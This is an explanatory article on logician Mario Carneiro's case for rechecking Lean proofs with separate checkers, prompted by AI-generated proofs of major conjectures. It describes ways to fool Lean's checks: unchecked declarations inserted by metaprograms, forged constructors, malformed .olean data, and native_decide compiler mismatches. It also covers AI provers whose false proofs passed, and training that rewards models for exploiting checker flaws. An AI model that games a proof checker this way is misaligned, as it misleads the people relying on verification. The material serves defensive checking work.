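# Mario Carneiro on whether AI-generated formal proofs can be trusted

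## How Lean checks a proof, and who Mario Carneiro is

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people, and lately AI systems, write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct, and a nonprofit, the Lean FRO, has developed it since 2023. Mathematicians adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library that held over 270,000 theorems from more than 750 contributors, according to a June 2026 talk on Lean. Mario Carneiro is a logician and programmer who has helped maintain Mathlib and who wrote a second checker for Lean's proofs. In public discussions since 2023, he has argued that when a proof's author may be trying to cheat, Lean's own "no errors" message is not enough, and a separate program has to check the finished proof again.

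His argument bears directly on several results of autumn 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026) reports in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Alpöge found the proof working with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), based on computer checks and a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted.

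Ten weeks earlier OpenAI had announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that OpenAI too published a Lean version alongside its paper. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observed that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more, since AI can generate it. He also noted that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on the same equations, had held back one of his own results because its Lean verification had not finished. Some mathematicians, then, already wait for Lean to check a theorem before they announce it.

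### From a line of text to a stored theorem

A very small theorem is enough to show what the verdict consists of. This one comes from the chapter on axioms in the manual, the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*:

```
theorem simple_equality (P : Prop) : (P ∨ False) = P := or_false P
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, and `∨` means "or". The line means that for any statement P, the statement "P or False" equals P. The part before `:=` gives the theorem's name and statement, and the part after it is the proof, which here uses `or_false`, a theorem already in Lean's library. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has the claimed type.

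Lean first parses the characters into a tree that records their grammatical structure. The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core language, a much sparser notation. For `simple_equality`, it only has to replace the signs `∨` and `=` with the underlying definitions, add the unwritten information that both sides of the equation are statements, and turn the proof into a function that takes any P and returns `or_false` applied to P.

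Most theorems need far more, so people write tactics, which are short commands such as an instruction to simplify an expression. The elaborator runs the programs behind these commands to search for a low-level proof. Anyone can write new programs of this kind, called metaprograms, inside a Lean file. They run during checking and can build proofs or alter what Lean has stored.

The low-level proof then goes to the kernel, a small C++ program that checks whether it follows the rules of Lean's logic. According to the online book *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel first checks that the theorem's name is not already in use, that the claimed statement is a type, and that the statement contains no stray variables. It then works out the type of the proof and compares it with the claimed statement. In the example, it looks up `or_false`, which states that "(p or False) = p" for every statement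 p, and replaces p with P, which gives exactly the statement of `simple_equality`.

The two sides of such a comparison don't have to be written identically, because the kernel can evaluate expressions. Colboubrani (2025) gives the example 1 + 1 = 2, with the one-word proof `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel evaluates 1 + 1, gets 2, and accepts the proof.

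Once the kernel accepts a declaration (a definition, theorem or axiom with its name and type), Lean adds it to the environment, the stored collection of declarations that later proofs may use. The next command in the file starts from this enlarged environment. After processing the whole file, Lean saves the file's declarations in an .olean file, laid out as they are in memory so that other files can load them quickly. A file that imports `simple_equality` loads the theorem from the .olean file instead of proving it again.

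When the kernel checked `simple_equality`, it therefore did not recheck the proof of `or_false`. It relied on the environment containing only declarations that had already passed. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean itself sends every declaration it adds through the kernel, but Lean is a very open system, and a metaprogram can, with some effort, insert an unchecked declaration. For that case the developers provide a replay tool, which sends the saved declarations through the kernel again.

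### Axioms, sorry and the command that lists them

A Lean theorem holds relative to its axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms.

The axiom `propext` (propositional extensionality) makes two statements equal whenever each implies the other. `Quot.sound` is used when related objects are grouped and treated as one. For example, the hours on a clock can be built from the whole numbers by relating any two that differ by a multiple of 12. The axiom then guarantees that related numbers, such as 3 and 15, give the same hour. `Classical.choice` produces a member of any type from a proof that the type has one, without giving a method for finding it. *Axioms and Computation*, a chapter of Lean's textbook, describes this principle as "entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation". Working mathematicians accept it anyway,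 and Lean relies on it to prove the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false.

The manual describes the three axioms as known to be consistent. However, an author can declare further axioms, and Lean cannot check whether a new one is harmless. The manual gives the example of an axiom that asserts False, from which 2 = 5 can be proved in one line. The kernel accepts that proof because the conclusion does follow from the axiom.

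A more ordinary gap is `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author leave a proof unfinished. Lean fills the gap with a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. It prints a warning where the `sorry` appears, but not at later theorems that depend on it. The editor shows a double blue check mark beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted, even if that theorem relies on an earlier one containing a `sorry`.

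The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, closes this gap by listing every axiom the proof depends on, directly or through other results. The list for `simple_equality` contains `propext`, which `or_false` depends on, while the list for 1 + 1 = 2 is empty. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof or something it uses is incomplete. Any other name outside the standard three axioms needs an explanation. Proofs by `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and accepts its answer, add such an axiom. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the command on the five main theorems of the Riemann proof and found only the three standard axioms (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

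An AI system has already produced false proofs that this command would catch. In April 2025 a reader noticed that some of the proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. The bug meant that a failed search could close the goal with `sorry` and print no warning. Niels Voss recounted the case in Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion thread on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, and pointed out that `#print axioms` would have exposed the problem.

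### The usual case for trusting a machine's proof

The standard argument for trusting a Lean proof predates current AI systems and applies whatever produced the proof. The finished proof is written in the kernel's small language, and the kernel checks it by fixed rules. If the author makes a mistake or a tactic has a bug, the kernel rejects the resulting proof. Logicians call this property the de Bruijn criterion. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who says that "we can ignore the possibility of bugs during search" and rely on a small checker applied to the result. The introduction to the Lean manual makes the same point about tactics.

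A language model can write a persuasive English proof with a gap that a tired referee may miss. Lean checks a proof by comparing types, so persuasiveness has no effect. Subramanian's (2026) notes on an MIT lecture by Cameron Freer, *Lean*, present a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs as a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics. On this view, a reader of the Riemann proof has to trust the checker and understand the theorem's statement, but does not have to read the 17 million lines.

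The argument is a good one for a low-level proof that someone hands to a checker. Most users instead see a message from a program that has just run the author's code. The assurances in *Type Checking in Lean 4* apply to proofs that a user exports from Lean. Anyone who skips that step is also trusting the elaborator, the parser and the rest of Lean outside the kernel, though the difference rarely matters when the author is honest.

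The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in December 2026, however, that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to (Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*). It is also doubtful that the DeepSeek model "tried" to do anything. But its false proofs got into a paper, and a checking procedure has to stop such proofs whatever caused them.

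The usual case can fail at four places:

- The environment may contain a declaration that a metaprogram inserted without the kernel's check, and later proofs can then cite it as established.
- The proof may depend on an axiom beyond the standard three, in which case it is worth only as much as that axiom.
- The formal statement may say something other than what its title or its English summary suggests. The kernel compares a proof with the statement in front of it and has no access to what anybody meant.
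- The kernel may itself contain a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement, such as the one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and that the developers fixed in July 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

### Mario Carneiro

Carneiro came to formal proofs more or less by chance. He was an undergraduate at Ohio State University, studying mathematics, computer science and physics, and was reading a textbook on axiomatic set theory when a random internet search led him to Metamath, whose contributors had already formalized half the book, as Carneiro recounted in *Mathematics in the Computer* (2021). Metamath consists of a minimal language for writing proofs, a program that verifies them, and a library of finished proofs. He has worked on formal proofs since 2013 and became a maintainer of Metamath. He used it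 to prove 37 of the 100 theorems that the Dutch computer scientist Freek Wiedijk lists as a benchmark for proof assistants. He also became a maintainer of Mathlib and contributed much of its code, according to Carneiro (2023), in *Metamath and Metamath Zero*. Metamath's verifier is separate from whatever wrote the proof, which is similar to the arrangement he later urged on Lean's users.

His master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), set out the logic that Lean's kernel implements and interpreted it within ordinary set theory. The Lean manual still cites it for a detailed description. By 2025, a project to check the thesis's theorems by computer was under way. In *Lean4Lean*, a short abstract on that project, Carneiro wrote that he could not say with confidence that no errors remained in the informal proof, "as it is a very delicate argument". The same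 project includes the second checker, also named Lean4Lean.

Carneiro earned a doctorate in pure and applied logic between the two, again at Carnegie Mellon. His defense announcement, *Metamath Zero dissertation defense* (Carneiro, 2022), gives the date as June 13, 2022, and the title as *Metamath Zero: From Logic, to Proof Assistant, to Verified Compiler*. Jeremy Avigad chaired the committee, which included Thomas Hales, who had spent years having his own proof of the Kepler conjecture checked by computer. Carneiro wrote Metamath Zero, a proof assistant that Voss describes as explicitly designed for adversarial use. After working as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon, he moved to Sweden, where Chalmers' *Mario Carneiro* page lists him as a postdoc in computing science. His Lean4Lean abstract also gives the University of Gothenburg as an affiliation.

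Carneiro's views on untrusted proofs are scattered across Zulip, mostly in short replies to other people's questions, and he has not set them out in a finished essay. In a typical message from March 2023, a few lines long, he defends writing Lean's elaborator in Lean itself because users can then reconfigure it at every level. (This openness also lets a metaprogram tamper with the environment.) The message is in *What is the kernel, really?*, a thread started by Murrills (2023). Another message, which lists what a Lean user has to trust, was later reused in *Type Checking in Lean 4*. One item is that somebody has actually checked the proofs, and Carneiro adds in brackets, "use external checkers to eliminate this".

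In December 2025 Voss compiled a dated index of the main Zulip threads on trusting Lean proofs. Carneiro appears in a September 2023 thread that began with a proof of False that `#print axioms` did not flag, and again that October with his own exploit involving `native_decide`. In November 2024 he answered a proposal to pay rewards for Lean proofs automatically, and in May 2025 he reported a soundness bug in the kernel. In these threads he wrote mostly about untrusted proofs from any source, and it was often others, including Jason Rute, who applied the point to AI.

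## Why Carneiro wants proofs checked again by a separate program

On September 23, 2023, the Lean programmer Jannis Limperg posted a short file in which Lean accepts a proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement. Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, explained that a metaprogram in the file adds an entry to the environment without sending it to the kernel, which would reject it. The entry is labeled as a theorem stating False, but the object attached as its proof doesn't prove it. The next line of the file proves False by citing this entry. The kernel does check that line, but accepts it because the environment already contains a theorem with the right statement.

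Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, replied that `#print axioms` listed nothing for such a result. The command looks for axioms, and Lean had stored the entry as a theorem. Buzzard asked what would happen if he finished his own proof and someone accused him of cheating this way. Limperg thought this was probably not a big problem, because people rarely use Lean against an opponent. The most realistic abuse he could think of was academic fraud, in which a scientist hides the trick inside an impressive-looking tactic.

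Another participant, Arthur Adjedj, wanted Lean to let users add declarations only through the function that calls the kernel. Adam Topaz disagreed because he liked that Lean 4 gives users control over everything. Adjedj then asked what Carneiro thought.

### Lean as a proof compiler

Carneiro answered the next day. He had known about the exploit for some time and hadn't wanted to make much of it, because it was "somewhat inherent to the lean 4 architecture". In Lean 3, the environment was a sealed C++ object that users could change only through a fixed set of functions. In Lean 4, it is an ordinary Lean data structure, and a Lean program can build one with any contents. A file can also redefine the commands people use to inspect it, including `#print axioms`. Someone who distrusts the author therefore can't rely on anything Lean displays while running the author's code.

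More broadly, he thought people should see proof assistants as "proof compilers". An ordinary compiler translates a program that people can read into low-level instructions for a machine. In this view, Lean translates a readable proof into a low-level one. It should produce correct proofs as a matter of quality, but certifying them is the job of a small, separate proof checker, which takes the low-level proof as input and runs in a different process.

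The separate process matters because code running in one process shares an address space, so a fault or a trick in the large program can overwrite data that the small one relies on. Carneiro called it "extremely risky" to put a large untrusted program and a small trusted one in the same process. He made an exception for programming languages whose rules prevent such interference and can't be bypassed. By his account, C++, Lean and OCaml don't meet this condition. Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, is written in OCaml.

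He also insisted that Limperg's file did not reveal a soundness bug. The bad proof never reached the kernel, so even a perfect kernel would have made no difference. Not everyone in the thread used the term "soundness bug" this way, and someone reading the finished theorem can't tell a skipped check from a faulty one. But the distinction matters for the remedy, which has to be outside the kernel.

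Carneiro and Lean's developers agreed on the remedy. Sebastian Ullrich, one of the developers, had already written that metaprograms running in the same process were "inherently problematic for absolute soundness". Leonardo de Moura had promised a small program that would load .olean files and recheck their declarations.

### Replaying a file

Kim Morrison, who works on Lean and Mathlib, had a prototype running within a day and released it on September 26 as lean4checker. It works as follows:

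1. Lean compiles the author's file as usual, runs its metaprograms, and saves the resulting declarations in an .olean file.
2. lean4checker starts as a fresh process and loads the environment that the file's imports provide.
3. It sends the file's own declarations to the kernel, each one after the declarations it depends on.
4. If the kernel accepts a declaration, lean4checker adds it to the new environment. If not, the check fails and the program names the culprit.

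In the third step, the kernel checks the false theorem in Limperg's file for the first time and rejects it. The metaprogram that added the theorem without this check does not run again.

The first version of lean4checker had a gap, which Henrik Böving, another Lean developer, suspected within hours of the release. It concerned types that users define by listing their constructors, the ways to build their members. The natural numbers, for instance, have one constructor for zero and one for the successor of a number. The kernel uses such a definition to generate declarations for the constructors and for a recursor, the rule that allows proofs by induction over the type. Because the kernel generates these itself, lean4checker skipped the copies in the .olean file. Böving asked whether somebody could insert a false declaration there.

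Nine minutes later, Carneiro posted a file that did so. The type False has no constructors, but his metaprogram gave it one. The file passed, although a theorem in the same file could not use the constructor because the replayed environment didn't contain it. However, Morrison pointed out that a second file could import the first and use the constructor.

Morrison wrote a fix within two hours. The new version compares every saved constructor and recursor with the one the kernel generates, and rejects the file if they differ. Morrison also added a mode called `--fresh`, which rebuilds the entire environment from scratch, including imports. This mode is much slower because it can't spread the work over several processors.

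Carneiro thought the underlying cause of the gap was that an environment records what the kernel produced, so replay has to work backwards to what Lean originally sent to the kernel. A dishonest author can falsify any detail that the replay program reconstructs. He mentioned similar exploits involving the built-in declarations for quotients, which Morrison's repair still skipped that morning. He would have preferred Lean to save the original declarations, much as Lean 3's export format did. Replay has to reconstruct them, so users must trust its code as well as the kernel. Morrison put this extra code at about 200 lines and invited people to attack it.

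Carneiro returned to lean4checker in October 2024, when Shreyas Srinivas wanted to add it to the Equational Theories project, in which the mathematician Terence Tao and many volunteers were settling millions of small algebra questions. In the thread *CI Lean Environment Check*, Srinivas (2024) argued that modern AI is unpredictable and "might discover these metaprogramming sorceries". Carneiro supported the idea and said that checking Mathlib would take 5 to 10 percent of the time needed to build it. He disapproved of Mathlib running the check only once a day. He also warned that lean4checker is not an external checker, because it runs Lean's own kernel in a new process, so a bug in that kernel would affect both Lean and the checker. According to the notice Lean's *Deprecated*, every copy of Lean from version 4.28.0 onward includes the tool under the name leanchecker.

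### Checking a project module by module

Checking a large proof means replaying every one of its files, or modules, not just the last. In September 2025, an AI system called Gauss had produced a long Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem. In the discussion that followed, Rute (2025), *Checking large AI generated projects*, one participant asked whether a checker had to load all the files into a single environment. Carneiro replied that it didn't. Each check establishes that a module is correct if its imports are correct, so the whole project is checked once somebody has run a check on every module.

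Suppose module A contains a false theorem that the kernel never checked. Module B imports A and derives a lemma from the false theorem. Module C imports B and uses the lemma to prove a famous conjecture.

- A replay of C alone succeeds. The tool loads A and B as they were saved, the lemma is there, and the proof of the conjecture follows from it.
- A replay of B alone succeeds for the same reason.
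- A replay of A fails, because the false theorem now has to go through the kernel.

If A had been correct, all three checks would have succeeded. The first would show that A is correct given Lean's own library, the second that B is correct given A, and the third that C is correct given both. The checks can run in any order or at the same time. A user can also stop at a library such as Mathlib if an earlier run has already checked it.

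It is easy to leave a module unchecked. In May 2025, Jason Rute asked Carneiro to try to break SafeVerify, a program that judges untrusted proofs by combining replay with checks on the theorem's statement and axioms (Rute 2025, *A better Lean checker*). Carneiro thought the program looked good, but he noticed that it did not check the submitted file's imports, so an author who controlled an imported file could put anything in it. SafeVerify's developer, who posts as GasStationManager, answered that his own website accepted only single files, whose imports came from a fixed installation of Lean. That answer was reasonable for the website, but not for a project like the one Gauss had produced.

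Carneiro also warned that an imported file can contain code that Lean runs while loading the file. A checker that loads such a file may therefore run the author's code before checking any declarations, even though the checker's process was supposed to be free of that code. He had considered this danger for lean4checker in 2023 and concluded that start-up code could not alter the relevant parts of its state without corrupting memory. Whether the danger is real therefore depends on how a particular checker loads its files. Compiling the proof is also risky, since a metaprogram can tamper with other files on the computer, and SafeVerify's documentation recommends compiling in a sandbox, an isolated part of the system.

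The .olean file is another weak point. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (January 2026), Hanson reported a malformed declaration that passed replay from .olean files but failed Comparator, an official tool that reads exported text. Böving, who helped design Comparator, explained that Lean copies an .olean file straight into memory and follows its pointers without validating them, so an object that no legal Lean code could build reaches the kernel intact. Exporting the proof turns every object into text, and the receiving program builds new objects from that text by the normal rules, so a malformed object does not get through.

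Joachim Breitner had foreseen this kind of attack in September 2023, and that same week Carneiro had described a proof compiler that would output the export format rather than an .olean file. Text formats can be exploited too. Days after his first report, James Hanson exploited how the older export format handled names, a weakness Carneiro had already flagged. The developers were about to replace that format with JSON, which marks more strictly where each piece of text ends. Hanson described the case in a discussion of rewards for proofs, Fomin (2024), *blockchain theorem bounties*.

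### Should Lean itself be trustworthy?

Two participants in Limperg's thread still saw a problem after the release of lean4checker. Petur Vetle, who wasn't worried about adversaries, wanted users to be able to compile a file, run `#print axioms` and be done. He thought that anyone who trusts Lean should be able to trust a proof that Lean accepts as valid. His example was a program that reads an item from a list. Lean normally requires a proof that the requested position exists, but a false theorem can be used to prove this for every position, and the program then reads past the end of the list.

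Carneiro replied, "Lean is not a proof checker, it is a proof assistant." Lean checks proofs as people write them so it can give helpful error messages. An author who gets around those checks loses only that help, because a proper checker will still reject the result.

Srinivas agreed that external checkers were needed, but he disagreed that this kind of exploit was no cause for worry. He was concerned that someone might import a library that depends on a hundred others, one of which contains a tactic that skips the kernel. Carneiro asked how people come to trust libraries in JavaScript or Rust. Srinivas answered that those languages are not proof checkers. A faulty program eventually crashes or fails a test, whereas a false theorem gives no sign that anything is wrong.

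Carneiro answered that users would know something was wrong when the checker rejected a declaration. They could then trace the fault to a module and a package, and he estimated that the work of narrowing it down grows only logarithmically with the amount of code. He compared a deliberate exploit in a library to malware, and said the user should remove it and stop dealing with whoever supplied it.

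Srinivas then asked how conference reviewers should handle a large Lean proof from anonymous authors. Johan Commelin, a mathematician, suggested running a checker over the proof and everything it depends on, and Srinivas agreed this would work very well. By then the two sides differed mainly about what Lean's ordinary message leads people to expect.

The objectors had the better case on that point. Peiran Wu, who was about to start a Lean study group, had heard that "if it compiles, it's correct" and had not known that a proof assistant differs from a proof checker. Carneiro's arrangement protects people who know they need the second program. Shipping leanchecker with Lean makes the check easier, but users still have to run it.

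### Accidents, money and reinforcement learning

Carneiro replied to Vetle that none of these issues matter without an adversary, and that "it is basically impossible to do this kind of thing by accident". He said the author would have to use very low-level functions that nobody uses in practice, or break Lean's type system. Eric Wieser had suggested earlier in the thread that badly written code for generating declarations might skip the kernel without any malice. Nobody gave an example, and Carneiro's claim seems about right for human authors.

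In November 2024, Vadim Fomin proposed a system that would automatically pay for any Lean proof its checker accepted. Carneiro warned him that people would think first about how to cheat, and that anyone running such a scheme would see it "cleaned out several times". He cited an earlier program that offered rewards for proofs in Coq (now called Rocq) and closed because participants broke the system too often. He wrote that Lean "is not designed for security" and recommended simpler systems for this purpose, such as Metamath, HOL Light or his own Metamath Zero. Fomin replied that there had to be some safe way to check a Lean proof.

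Reinforcement learning creates a similar incentive even when no person is trying to cheat. A model attempts a proof many times, a checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the checker accepted. If an attempt happens to pass because of a flaw in the checker, training reinforces it just as it would a real proof.

Buzzard had joked about this in 2023, writing that it would be interesting to see language models discover Limperg's trick and win gold medals with it. By May 2025 it was a practical concern. Rute stressed that a model could find a bug by trying millions of things at random and then learn to repeat it, without any devious plan. He pointed to the false proofs from DeepSeek-Prover V2, which had used an everyday tactic, with no metaprogram in the file. Although that case did not involve the tampering Carneiro had in mind, it shows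 that "by accident" is too narrow a test for machine-written proofs, because a training process can search for unlikely failures on a scale that no careless human could match.

GasStationManager (2025) made the argument most fully in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, where he expected a "constant arms race" between models and checkers. He proposed mixing statements known to be false into the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, developers know the checker has a flaw. But he warned that if developers discard every model caught this way, they may be left with models that exploit the checker only on other problems. Rute added that a model might never attempt a plainly false statement but use the same flaw on a plausible one.

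Rute doubted that the arms race had to be endless, because the part of the system that needs protecting could be a small amount of heavily inspected code, and other checkers could examine the same proofs. GasStationManager accepted that this might be enough for ordinary proofs, but not for people who also need to trust compiled programs. He was most troubled that training rewards a model for breaking the checker, and that nobody is warned when it succeeds.

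Chris Bailey, who wrote the external checker nanoda, observed that replaying a full environment is too slow to use inside a training loop, which makes the problem harder to fix. Rute suggested using a fast check during training and a strict one for published results, and treating any disagreement between them as evidence of a bug or an exploit. This would keep false proofs out of the published results, but a model could still learn to exploit the fast check unless the developers also ran the strict one often enough during training to notice.

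Breitner said he had not seen an AI agent attack Lean unprompted, which suggests that such behavior is still rare, or at least hard to recognize. In the 2026 post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether AI cheating will get past Lean experts. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of discussion involving two or more experienced Lean programmers. Both men expect AI systems to cheat. Max thinks that training on Lean will make the cheating subtle enough to fool the experts. Thomas, who writes metaprograms for a living, is betting that the experts will catch it, because they can load the exported proof into a clean copy of Lean and examine it in many ways without running any of the author's code.

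## Whether the checked proof proves the claimed theorem

A file that passes replay may still lack the theorem its author announced, depend on an extra axiom, or contain a theorem that means something other than what readers think. The false proofs from DeepSeek-Prover V2 would have passed replay because Lean had never stored their theorems.

### A theorem missing from its own file

DeepSeek released the model in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, and tested both on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from an American undergraduate competition, written in Lean. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), the company's researchers reported that the large model had solved 49 of them and that the small one had unexpectedly solved 13 that the large one had not. They noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into an ordinary number,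 and presented this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek printed two of the small model's proofs in an appendix. In Jiang's thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), Wang Jingting pointed out that both used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem to finish the current step, and that nothing else in either proof seemed to contribute much. One of the problems is to prove that a certain product ab is at most n. The model rewrote both sides with `Cardinal.toNat` and left the inequality, which is the whole problem, to `apply?`. Readers found a third such proof among DeepSeek's solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems.

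People in the threads disagreed about what Lean had done with these theorems. Some thought it had accepted proofs containing `sorry`, and others that it had never stored the theorems. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the fault through Lean's source code. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, it worked as follows:

1. `apply?` found nothing that finished the step, so it closed the step with a kind of `sorry` that Lean should create only after reporting an error. It had reported none.
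2. `Cardinal.toNat` introduced a universe level that did not occur in the theorem's statement. (Universe levels are the ranks that Lean gives to types to avoid paradoxes.) Lean treats this as an error.
3. Lean suppressed the error message because it contained that kind of `sorry`, which normally means that the user has already seen an error.
4. The error still stopped the elaborator before it sent the theorem to the kernel. Lean prints its usual warning about `sorry` only at that later stage, so the warning never appeared either.

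The theorem was therefore missing from the environment. Since version 4.13.0, Lean has continued past the universe error, stored the theorem with its `sorry`, and printed the warning. Kim Morrison confirmed the difference with a program that Rob Lewis had written to grade homework. On 4.9.0 the program reported that the declaration was missing, and on 4.15.0 it reported that the proof contained `sorry`. Morrison called the fault a user interface bug, not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else.

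Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, said that prover's checking program relied on Lean's warning messages and V2's probably did too. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, noted that lean4checker alone would not have helped, since it rechecks only what is in the file. `#print axioms` would have worked, but only because it returns an error when the theorem doesn't exist.

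In his thread *soundness bug* (October 2023), Carneiro gave a warning that covers this case. He wrote that seeing lean4checker succeed is not enough without also looking at the theorem statements. He made the point again in Rute's May 2025 discussion of a better checker, where he said that an .olean file can be well formed and still prove nothing, "since it could just be empty".

The effect on DeepSeek's main results was small. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran SafeVerify on the large model's 49 proofs, and all of them passed. He also compared them with the original problems and found two formal statements with errors that made them much too easy. With those corrected, the score was 47. Rute reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had updated its paper to describe the exploit.

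### Which axioms the proof used

lean4checker does not report which axioms a theorem uses, and it will pass a proof that depends on a harmful one. `#print axioms` finds them with a function called `CollectAxioms`. The function starts from the theorem, looks up every definition and theorem mentioned in its statement and proof, and does the same for each of those until it finds nothing new. It records every axiom it meets on the way.

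Rute did not want a high-stakes check to depend on this function. He knew of two cases in which the command had given a misleading list, and a Mathlib maintainer had told him that it was not part of Lean's soundness guarantees. Thomas Zhu had found one of these cases. After Lean began processing parts of a file in parallel, the general environment in version 4.19.0 could contain a theorem that the kernel had not accepted into its own environment. `CollectAxioms` ignored such theorems, so a proof by `sorry` appeared to use no axioms. Lean printed an error in that case, and the developers soon fixed the function. But Zhu worried that a later bug might hide the error too, as had just happened to DeepSeek.

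Carneiro thought it would be a mistake to discourage people from using `CollectAxioms`. As far as he knew, it gives the right answer whenever the kernel has built the environment. Replaying the file ensures this and so rules out tricks like Limperg's. SafeVerify collects the axioms only after replay. He had not audited the recent changes to the kernel's environment, but had no reason to distrust them.

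Zhu agreed that his bug did not affect SafeVerify, but he still wanted a stronger guarantee. One of his proposals was to turn each extra axiom into an explicit assumption. If a theorem C depends on an axiom A, a program would build a proof of "A implies C" and pass it to a checker that allows only the three standard axioms. If the collector had missed an axiom, this check would fail.

Carneiro's defense is convincing if the checker replays the file first, but most people just type `#print axioms` at the end of the author's own file.

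### Proofs that run compiled code

Some proofs reduce to a long calculation with a yes-or-no answer. The tactic `decide` makes the kernel do the calculation using its own rules, which is slow. `native_decide` runs compiled code instead, which can be several orders of magnitude faster.

Carneiro argued in *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025) that using `native_decide` requires much more trust than people usually say. They usually mention the compiler, but he wrote that the user is trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". Lean lets programmers tell the compiler to run different code in place of a function, such as a faster version or a routine written in C. The kernel reasons about the original function while the computer runs the replacement, and Lean does not generally check that the two agree. If someone supplies a replacement that gives a different answer, `native_decide`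 can prove a false statement.

At the time, `#print axioms` showed the same entry, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, for honest and dishonest uses. Carneiro posted an example in which none of the usual ways of inspecting a finished file revealed the replacement. He concluded that the entry was useful only to people who wanted to confirm it was absent.

Henrik Böving objected that this was too harsh on `bv_decide`, a tactic that also runs compiled code and handles problems about fixed-length binary numbers. The only replacements it can use are in Lean's core library, where anyone can review them. Carneiro answered that someone reading the finished proof can't tell whether `bv_decide` or something else put the entry there. To rely on it having come from `bv_decide`, the reader would have to trust the elaborator and everything else that ran.

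In 2023 even that entry could be missing. Carneiro had found that a proof could use the mechanism behind `native_decide` directly, without the axiom. He applied it to a function with a random result. Lean recorded the result once as true and once as false, which gave a proof of False, and `#print axioms` listed nothing. Within hours Morrison wrote a change that made the mechanism depend on an axiom, so that every use would show up. (The first draft of this axiom itself asserted False, and Carneiro asked for a true one.)

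In *Trusting native_decide*, Voss (2025) asked how anyone could rigorously trust the method, since verifying the whole compiler might cost tens of millions of dollars. Carneiro said a more limited tactic that handled pure computation and ignored user-supplied replacements would be very useful. He also wanted a version of `#print axioms` for `native_decide` that would list the risky features a particular proof had used. When Voss asked how confident he was that the replacements in Lean's own core were consistent, Carneiro answered, "it's definitely not".

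AI systems use the method too. *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025) gives the examples of Kimina-Prover, Claude Opus 4.5 and Aristotle, the prover that the company Harmonic used on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. GasStationManager considered most of these uses harmless. To check, he set up a Claude agent that tries to replace each use with an ordinary proof. The agent eventually succeeded on Aristotle's Olympiad solutions and on the few Kimina proofs he tried, so those proofs did not need the compiled code.

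In the same thread, Mirek Olšák argued that Lean should eventually verify its compiler and trust `native_decide`, because the kernel will never be as fast. Böving replied that the developers did not want to repair a correctness proof every time they changed the compiler, and that a separate, trusted engine for calculations was more realistic. Morrison wanted AI companies to turn `native_decide` off by default.

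A case from September 2026 supports Carneiro's view of the core library. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault that the security firm found with the help of GPT-5.6, in a function that extracts part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the extracted part was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it was not, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction. Nobody had to supply a dishonest replacement. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The developers fixed the memory problem within hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

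The axiom list that Trail of Bits printed also shows that Lean now records `native_decide` differently. Besides the three standard axioms, the list contains `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, where `flt` is the name of the theorem. Unlike the old shared entry, this one identifies the theorem that introduced the compiled answer. It still doesn't list the replacements the compiled code used, so Carneiro has only part of the tracking he asked for. A checker that searches only for the old name would miss the new entry, but one that rejects everything except the three standard axioms would catch it.

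### Matching the proof to the claim

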